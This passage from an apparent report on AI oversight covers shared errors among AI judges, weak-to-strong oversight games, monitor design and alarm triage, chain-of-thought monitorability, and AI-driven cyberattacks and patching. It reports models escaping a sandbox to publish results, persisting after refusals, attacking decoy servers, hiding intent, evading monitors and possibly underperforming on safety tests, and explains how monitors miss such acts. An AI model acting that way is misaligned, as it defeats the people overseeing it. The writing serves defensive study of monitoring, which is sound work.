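Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine AI judges, which marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity and marks were still correlated (0.35 to 0.65) after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They could not show that similarity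 caused the bias, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

They also tested 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA values, meaning their mistakes were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

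Kim and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by checking how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University (Helm) and one by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

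Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for other features such as accuracy. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where this information was available. Observed agreement was almost 30 points above chance, so choosing a checker from another developer removes only a small part of the overlap. Some of the overlap is also hard to predict. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

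### Later evidence on shared mistakes

Research from 2026 mostly supports these findings. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They criticised CAPA for counting agreement on right answers, since a backup's usefulness depends on whether both models fail. They also allowed for wrong options that most models tend to choose. CAPA does not, because it assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

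Models still shared more failures than chance would predict. To find pairs that shared fewer, Tieman and Markou measured how much smaller a compression program could make two models' answers together than separately. The more space this saves, the more similar the patterns in the answers. The excess of shared failures was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones. When they compared the answers by meaning instead, the excess was almost the same for similar and different pairs. The compression method needs no access to a model's internal workings, so a developer could use it to screen checkers from other companies. Nobody has yet shown that choosing checkers this way catches more errors.

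Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models from six families. They gave extra weight to easy questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since these more likely reveal a shared blind spot. Judges that shared more failures with a model were more likely to approve its wrong answers (a correlation of about 0.5). When several judges voted, giving less weight to those that overlapped most improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

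Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unknown quantities. On one set of questions, averaging the answers of 15 models did not reduce their bias, whereas it would have fallen almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, which differs from Kim and colleagues' result.

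Some of the measured overlap between models' errors may not matter for monitoring. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model. A tendency to choose option C may make two models look alike on a multiple-choice test, but it would not affect how they read code.

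It is also unclear whether shared mistakes will become a larger problem as models improve. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that greater capability removes one-off errors faster than shared ones, and cites Goel and Kim in support. In the beta-factor model, β would then rise as each model's failure rate fell. In the earlier example, two layers that each fail 10% of the time with a β of 0.1 fail together 1.8% of the time. If better models halve each layer's failure rate but β rises to 0.4, the joint failure rate rises slightly, to 2.1%.

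*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied from one run to the next. In several settings, larger models' failures varied more than those of smaller ones. Random failures are less likely to coincide, so the overlap measured on short questions may overstate the overlap on long tasks. A developer should therefore measure the overlap on the kind of work the monitor will check.

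### How far ahead the stronger model can get

Early experiments were encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people answering hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the people or the chatbot alone. In 2023 Burns and colleagues found that a larger model could become more accurate than the smaller one that taught it, despite the teacher's errors. Dung and Mai note that this effect, called weak-to-strong generalisation, did not occur on every task.

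Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The small teachers, trained specifically for each task, averaged 79.2% accuracy. The larger students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' answers. Training on correct answers instead took them to 86.3%. Some of the improvement came from abilities the students already had but did not use well, and some from things only the teacher got right. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's.

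These results concern training, where a student can learn a general pattern despite some wrong examples. A monitor has to catch specific errors, which the stronger model may be trying to hide. Engels and colleagues studied this harder case with four games in which one model tries to defeat another's oversight. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. As in chess, a 400-point lead means that the higher-rated model should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

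| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Which side gains more from greater capability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by a group of five players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that passes its tests | Stronger model | 10.0% |
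| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is much higher than those for the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. All four estimates fall further as the gap between the models widens. They already assume a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. They also assume the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time.

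The estimates are extrapolated from fitted lines, not counted directly. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest monitors. The attackers had also been told to deceive, and a model with a lasting aim of its own might behave differently. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a stronger model misled its weaker supervisor, and did so more as the gap between them grew.

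No general figure exists for the capability gap at which a monitor stops working, so a developer has to set one for each task. It can test the monitor against increasingly capable models, plot the success rate, and estimate the capability at which that rate will fall below an acceptable level. Under the rating formula that Engels and colleagues used, a monitor that catches 75% of attempts is rated about 190 points above the attacker for that task. If the next model is 100 points better at hiding its attempts, the monitor will catch about 63%. After another 100 points, it will catch about 49%. A developer that required at least 60% would have to replace the monitor before using the second new model.

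The replacement must be more capable, so the developer has to establish trust in it from the beginning, using a shorter record. Repeating this for each generation of models adds risk. If each handover had a 10% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one would fall below half after seven handovers.

### Comparing the candidates

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
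| Older model from the same developer | The developer knows its training and record | Likely to share training data and methods with the model it checks |
| Weaker model from another developer | Less likely to approve familiar-looking mistakes | Much of the overlap remains, and its training is harder to inspect |
| Narrow classifier, trained to recognise one kind of problem | Its mistakes differ more from those of general models | May miss problems unlike its training examples |
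| Human reviewer | Can consider purposes and consequences that the other checkers were not told about | Too slow to read everything |

Lu and colleagues found that models were worst at checking their own answers and better at checking answers from another model family. Strong models were particularly likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or close relatives. Some already checked their work while solving a problem, so a second look by the same model added little. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. This favours a checker from another developer, even though Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer had only a modest effect on the mistakes themselves. Checkers may be swayed by a familiar style of reasoning as well as by shared gaps in knowledge, which could explain the difference.

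Lu and colleagues also found that models that were better at solving problems were better at checking the work of models from other families. Choosing a weaker model because it is easier to trust therefore means catching fewer errors.

Narrow classifiers may be more independent of the model they check than either kind of general model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that large language models tended to misclassify the same documents, and that their errors overlapped less with those of RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that researchers train for specific tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites several cases where feedback from small specialised checkers improved a strong model's work. But a narrow classifier can miss problems outside its training, so one trained to spot stolen passwords will not notice a dangerous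 chemical dose.

Human errors also differ from those of AI models, if the forecasting figures are a guide. The main limit on human review is volume. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, so a developer has to decide which cases a person will see. Human review also becomes less independent when developers train models on human approval, because the training favours errors that people miss.

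These differences can reverse the ranking of the candidates. In an invented example, an older model from the same developer catches 90% of a general collection of failures, and a model from another developer catches 80%. On failures by the particular model they are to check, the older model catches 70% and the outside model 78%. The outside model is therefore the better choice if the developer trusts both equally.

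## Running the monitor and acting on its alarms

After choosing a monitor, a developer has to decide what it reads, whether it acts before or after an agent's action takes effect, how suspicious something must look to raise an alarm, and who responds. Each choice limits the others. Reading more of an agent's work takes more computing power, and responding to more alarms takes more of people's time.

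### What the monitor reads

The simplest monitor checks one action at a time, such as a command to delete a file. This is quick, and it works when the action is plainly harmful by itself. It works less well for an agent that runs for hours or days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instruction to post them on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then published the results. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. Each attempt might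 look like ordinary troubleshooting on its own, but a monitor that reads the whole record would see an hour of them, which is a clear warning.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before running, so its low rating may partly reflect luck.

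In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier and had seen no serious circumvention since. The replay used real failures, which makes it better evidence than an invented test. But OpenAI published no detection rate from the replay and had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind.

A monitor can also read the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, compares monitors that see different parts of the record. The monitor in the main comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's predecessor to Astra.

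| What the monitor reads | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Intentions that the model writes down | Harm that the model does with little written reasoning |
| Actions and their results only | Plainly destructive acts | Deliberately poor work, which looks like an honest mistake |
| Both | Most sabotage that leaves a trace in the actions | Some deliberately poor work |

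Detection rates varied widely with the type of harm. When testers told Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that read both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. When they told it to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of the cases. On coding tasks, that layer caught fewer than half, even when nobody had asked the model to hide what it was doing. A developer therefore needs to measure the detection rate separately for each kind of harm.

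### Before or after the action takes effect

A monitor that must approve each action makes the agent wait. If a check takes three seconds and a task takes 1,000 actions, checking adds 50 minutes. A monitor that runs alongside the agent adds no delay, but its alarms come late. If it needs 30 seconds to raise an alarm and the agent acts every two seconds, the agent will take 15 more actions before the alarm.

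OpenAI uses both arrangements. In its coding agent, Codex, the Auto-review feature has a second model check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it judges unsafe. A broader monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes.

Whether the monitor checks an action before or after it happens should depend mainly on whether someone can undo it. A monitor can check changes to a test copy of a program afterwards, but the water utility's agent should have to wait for approval before changing the live dosing program. The same applies to sending confidential data or making a payment. If only 2% of the 1,000 actions need approval first, the delay falls from 50 minutes to one.

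An agent may keep trying after an action is blocked. In tests of how models react to a refusal from Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol persisted in 5% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. Persistence after a refusal is enough reason to raise an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The company's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches nine harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 417 hours, or a seven-hour day for about 60 people.

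Most of the monitor's alarms are false, even though it is fairly accurate, because harmful actions are very rare. The 0.5% false alarm rate applies to almost a million harmless actions, and the 90% detection rate to only ten harmful ones. Catching all ten would leave just as many false alarms to review. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless actions.

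Developers therefore use AI to sort the alarms as well as to raise them. A second check can be slower and more thorough because it reads only what the first has flagged. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About eight true and 250 false alarms remain, and reviewing them takes about 22 hours, or a day's work for three people. But about two harmful actions a day now get through instead of one.

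The second check can only discard alarms, so it cannot catch the harmful action that the first check missed. The company could instead run two equally good monitors on every action and review whatever either of them flagged. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same harmful action only once every ten days, but people would have to review nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. If both monitors missed the same cases, as similar models often do, one harmful action a day would still get through, and the second monitor would add expense without catching any more harmful actions.

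Shared misses are also hard to notice. Suppose that one day all ten harmful actions are of a new kind that neither check recognises. The reviewers would receive about 250 alarms instead of 258, a difference too small to look unusual.

Both checks can also raise false alarms on the same harmless actions. If the second check keeps half of the first's false alarms instead of 5%, the daily review takes more than 200 hours. The company should test the second check on alarms that the first has raised, because it may score much better on a general collection of cases.

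### Setting the threshold

Many monitors score each action for how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also produces more false alarms. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
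|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 3% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Medium | 9 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 417 hours |
| High | 7 | 0.05% | 500 | 42 hours |

A company can choose its alarm threshold based on how many reviewers it has. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms can handle 720 of them at five minutes each. With no second check, the false alarm rate has to stay near 0.07%, so the company must set the threshold almost at the high level and accept that nearly three in ten harmful actions will get through. If a second check removes 95% of the false alarms, the same ten people can handle a first monitor with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The first check should therefore miss as few harmful actions as possible, and the second should filter out the false alarms. OpenAI's production system follows this pattern, with a first layer that is meant to catch more than the second.

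OpenAI's system card describes a test to predict how Astra would behave as a coding agent. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last part of each with simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor then graded the results from 0 to 4. Levels 1 and 2 cover milder problems, such as overstating success, while level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

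| Flags | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or above | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| Level 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |

These rates include both correct flags and false alarms. At a million tasks a day, Astra's rate would produce about 630 flags at level 3 or above, which people could review in 52 hours, and about 136,000 milder flags, which would take more than 11,000 hours. A developer can still analyse the milder flags in aggregate. In this simulation, for example, Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials, although it was flagged less often overall.

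### Who answers an alarm and what they can stop

At OpenAI, the highest-priority alarms page the security team, and less urgent ones wait. The company aims to have automated monitors notify its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of a severe incident. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 900 actions in half an hour, so for fast agents the system has to pause the work automatically and let people decide afterwards whether to resume it.

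For outside users, the person who responds to an alarm is often the one who set the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex may get a request to review a paused action before they continue. Tasks sent through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Astra, stop instead. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

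Users know what they asked for, so they can quickly recognise many false alarms. But they want the job finished, and the harm may fall on someone else. If an agent has broken into another company's server to complete a task, the user is a poor judge of whether it should carry on. A developer could let users dismiss alarms about their own files and send alarms involving anyone else to its own staff.

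Whoever reviews the alarm needs the authority to stop the agent and withdraw its access without first asking the team whose project depends on the agent. They also need to know how to stop it safely, because pausing an agent halfway through a change to a pump's control program might leave the plant in a worse state than either the old program or the new one would. The utility should decide in advance which state the equipment returns to when an agent stops.

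False alarms are a problem here too. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. It has said it will keep adjusting the system to reduce these interruptions.

When software sends requests to Astra one at a time, without an identifier that links them, OpenAI still monitors them and can send alerts, but it can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. Because OpenAI has committed not to retain some customers' data, a detailed explanation of a pause is not always available.

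A developer also has to monitor its own tests and training, where an agent may have fewer restrictions than a released product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the company's production guardrails would have detected the July breach, which began in an internal test. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every internal Astra workload that uses tools, including training runs and evaluations, with alarms that page people who can stop the work. It introduced similar monitoring for outside users when it released the model. OpenAI also says it is putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring so that it can intervene faster.

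### How long the chain of thought will stay useful

Reading a model's chain of thought as well as a record of its actions may show why it acted as it did. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not reveal whether it lacked the ability to do better or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI (2025) reported that reading models' reasoning had helped it detect when they subverted coding tests, deceived users or gave up on hard problems.

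The same research found that when developers penalised models during training for "bad thoughts" in their chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. If a grader marks down written plans to cheat, a model can improve its score either by not cheating or by not writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries to keep its training graders from judging the chain of thought.

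This is harder than it sounds. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the information available to it), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure from such grading would make the reasoning less informative.

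Keeping graders away may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card traces most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but those that read everything generally did worse.

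Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it followed instructions about the content or style of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

Astra also needs written reasoning less, which leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with less to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

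OpenAI was fairly confident that direct grading of the chain of thought had not contributed significantly to Astra's greater control, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. It was still investigating. Until it finds the cause, it can't be sure that the next model will be easier to monitor.

OpenAI responds to these findings by saying that monitoring is an additional layer and that the model's own alignment is the main protection. It reports that Astra respects restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, praises OpenAI's statements about monitoring but argues that they play down how much monitorability has been lost. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes. His worry doesn't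 establish that this is happening, but OpenAI's own tests suggest that its monitors would be unlikely to catch it reliably.

The two layers are also less separate than OpenAI's reply implies, because some of the evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its reasoning. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. A model that wrote down less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better, so the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 may overstate the improvement.

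Other tests avoid this problem by looking at what the model did. One gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a decoy server that held the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in this situation, but it covers only a few kinds of temptation. Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor.

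OpenAI has said that it will not let chain-of-thought monitorability decline further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It is studying alternatives, including monitoring the patterns of activity inside the model, which does not depend on what the model writes. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on chain-of-thought monitorability with proper technical specifications. He was concerned that other developers might adopt designs that make reasoning less readable even if OpenAI did not.

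### Signs that a monitor is failing

Alarms that nobody reads or acts on are the clearest sign that monitoring is failing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the alert did not stop the evaluation.

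A company can look for this problem in its records by measuring how long alarms wait, how long each review takes, and how many alarms reviewers close without opening the evidence. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example had to review all 5,000 alarms in their 60 hours, they would have 43 seconds for each. The records might show that they had reviewed every alarm, even though they could not have read most of them properly.

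Another sign is a threshold that is gradually raised to save time. Moving from the medium to the high threshold in the table cuts review time by 90% but triples the number of harmful actions that get through. People notice the time saved at once but don't see the missed actions, and they may even mistake the fall in alarms for an improvement in the agents' behaviour. Someone other than the people who review the alarms should approve each change, after seeing how many known failures the monitor catches at the new setting.

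Checking a random sample of the actions the monitor passed will rarely reveal the harmful ones it missed. In the example, about 995,000 actions a day go unflagged, and one of them is harmful. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of them every day would expect to find a harmful one roughly every two years and nine months.

The practical alternative is to plant known failures among the agents' real work, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. A planted failure should test the monitor, but also whether the second check keeps the alarm, whether a person opens it, and whether that person can stop the agent. The company should run the test in a copy of its systems if the planted action could do damage.

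For the most serious harms, planted failures may be the only test available. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial cases meant to test the monitor have ever triggered the highest level on its severity scale, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Without the artificial cases, OpenAI could not have told from the monitor's record whether it could recognise such a plan. A company should also keep adding test cases from real incidents, as OpenAI did after it paused its long-running model.

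## Securing software and networks against AI-driven attacks

Monitoring can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, and it misses some attacks by the agents it does cover. In those cases, the outcome depends on how well the targeted computers are protected. Most of the ways to protect them are familiar. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote-access services. AI lets attackers search for these openings faster and more cheaply.

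An organisation can first find exposed systems and fix known flaws to keep attackers out, then limit access and divide the network to restrict how far they get once inside. Replacing code prone to memory errors removes a whole class of flaws but takes years. How much of this an organisation can finish in time depends on how fast AI models improve at cyberattacks and how soon anyone can download one that does them well.

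### How well AI models attack a test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out the attack alone. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second test network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

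AISI also measures the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure them well. AISI listed no newer estimate among its posts up to late November 2026.

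These results overstate the danger to a well-run network in one respect, because the test networks have no staff looking for intruders and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security evaluator Irregular, reports that in tests on a range of targets, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Hardening still works against one of the strongest available models, at least in those tests. However, many real networks are closer to AISI's undefended test networks than to Irregular's hardened targets.

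### The defenders' head start

The strongest models first appear in a form that their developers control, which gives defenders a chance to use them to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities become widely available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tests of separate skills, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from fewer tests, run on simulated networks. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated a lag of about four months for AI capabilities in general.

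The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By this measure, the head start lasted three to four months.

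On average, however, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in for about 20 and Kimi K3 for none, so by that measure the head start remained.

A success rate of one in ten could still be enough for an attacker. If that rate held across attempts, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The test included only ten attempts, however, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the test network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither performed as well as Kimi K3. On a real network, each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

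Hospitals and water utilities without access to the restricted model benefit from the head start only when others find and fix flaws for them. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) describes an appeal by more than 100 technology, security and financial firms to give infrastructure operators wider access to defensive models. Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse or leak the capability, which would shorten the head start for everyone.

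### Finding out what is exposed

An organisation can't protect a device it has forgotten, so its first job is to list every system reachable from the internet, then scan its own addresses from outside and compare the results with the list. If a utility's list has 40 devices and the scan finds 46, the six unlisted devices are the most urgent problem because nobody has been maintaining them.

Automated scanning has made it unsafe for operators of industrial plants to assume, as they used to, that attackers are unlikely to find an obscure device. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier. The figures are self-reported, and the increase may partly reflect greater awareness.

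Attacks on hundreds of American water systems in 2026 exploited simple weaknesses. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should never have been online. They had default passwords or none, and nothing separated them from the rest of the network.

A utility can take such a device off the internet or change its password without new software from the manufacturer. A small utility could do this for most of its devices well within four months, and would gain more from it than from any advanced tool. It has to repeat the scan, though, because a contractor may reconnect a device to make remote repairs easier. If the same device keeps appearing in the scans, that suggests staff need a safer way to reach it.

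### Fixing known flaws before attackers use them

A software flaw remains a danger until someone finds it, the maintainer writes and releases a fix (a patch), and each user installs it. The release puts users under time pressure, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was.

Defenders may have months to find a flaw with a restricted model, but only days to install the patch once the flaw is disclosed. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures for flaws that attackers used widely. In 2018–19, an average of about two months passed between disclosure and first use. By 2023 the average was five days, and attackers sometimes had a working method before disclosure.

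Organisations are slow to patch even the software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches, using a US government list of such flaws. CyberScoop reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a listed flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%, so the 43-day median probably describes mainly the flaws they finished fixing.

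*Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports that the median organisation also faced about 50% more of these critical flaws than the year before, when the median was 11, according to CyberScoop. The earlier completion rate of 38% works out to about four of 11 flaws fixed, and 26% of 16 or 17 is also about four. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that organisations were fixing as many flaws as before while facing more of them.

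AI does not explain the decline, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). That surge may have added to the backlog since.

Some patches have to pass through several companies. Android, Google's operating system for phones, uses the Linux kernel as its core, and a separate community maintains that kernel. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how long Linux fixes for 17 flaws took to reach Android. On Google's own Pixel phones, the median delay was 181 days for the cases Google had patched, and slightly more than half of the cases were still unpatched in the latest release examined.

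Operational technology takes even longer to patch. Around 2017, manufacturers took an average of 150 days to fix flaws in the software that operators use to supervise industrial equipment, according to SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days*. Operators then have to install the fix. In a survey by TXOne, a company that sells security products for industrial equipment, 85% of organisations did not patch regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often, according to SecurityWeek. The main reasons were a lack of staff or expertise (48%), fear of disruption (47%) and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%).

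| Job | Measured or estimated time | Possible in four months (about 120 days)? | Possible in seven months (about 210 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a patch for a flaw that attackers already use | Median of 43 days | Yes, but organisations leave most such flaws partly unfixed | Yes, with the same limit |
| Get a Linux fix onto a Pixel phone | Median of 181 days where Google had patched | Usually not | About half the time at best |
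| Obtain and install a fix for industrial control software | 150 to 240 days, if the manufacturer takes 150 and the operator patches quarterly | No | Sometimes |

The last row combines an old average with a typical maintenance schedule, so it is only a rough guide. Some equipment never gets the fix. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) reports that scans covering 15 types of industrial communication found known flaws still unpatched years after disclosure.

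Faster patching also carries risks. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies, warned in November 2026 that a change meant to improve a system can interrupt a service. Its statement, in Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, recommends careful testing and staged rollouts. An operator with ten similar pumps could patch one, watch it for a week and then patch the rest. The wait adds a week to a job that may already have taken months, but it prevents a faulty patch from stopping all ten pumps at once.

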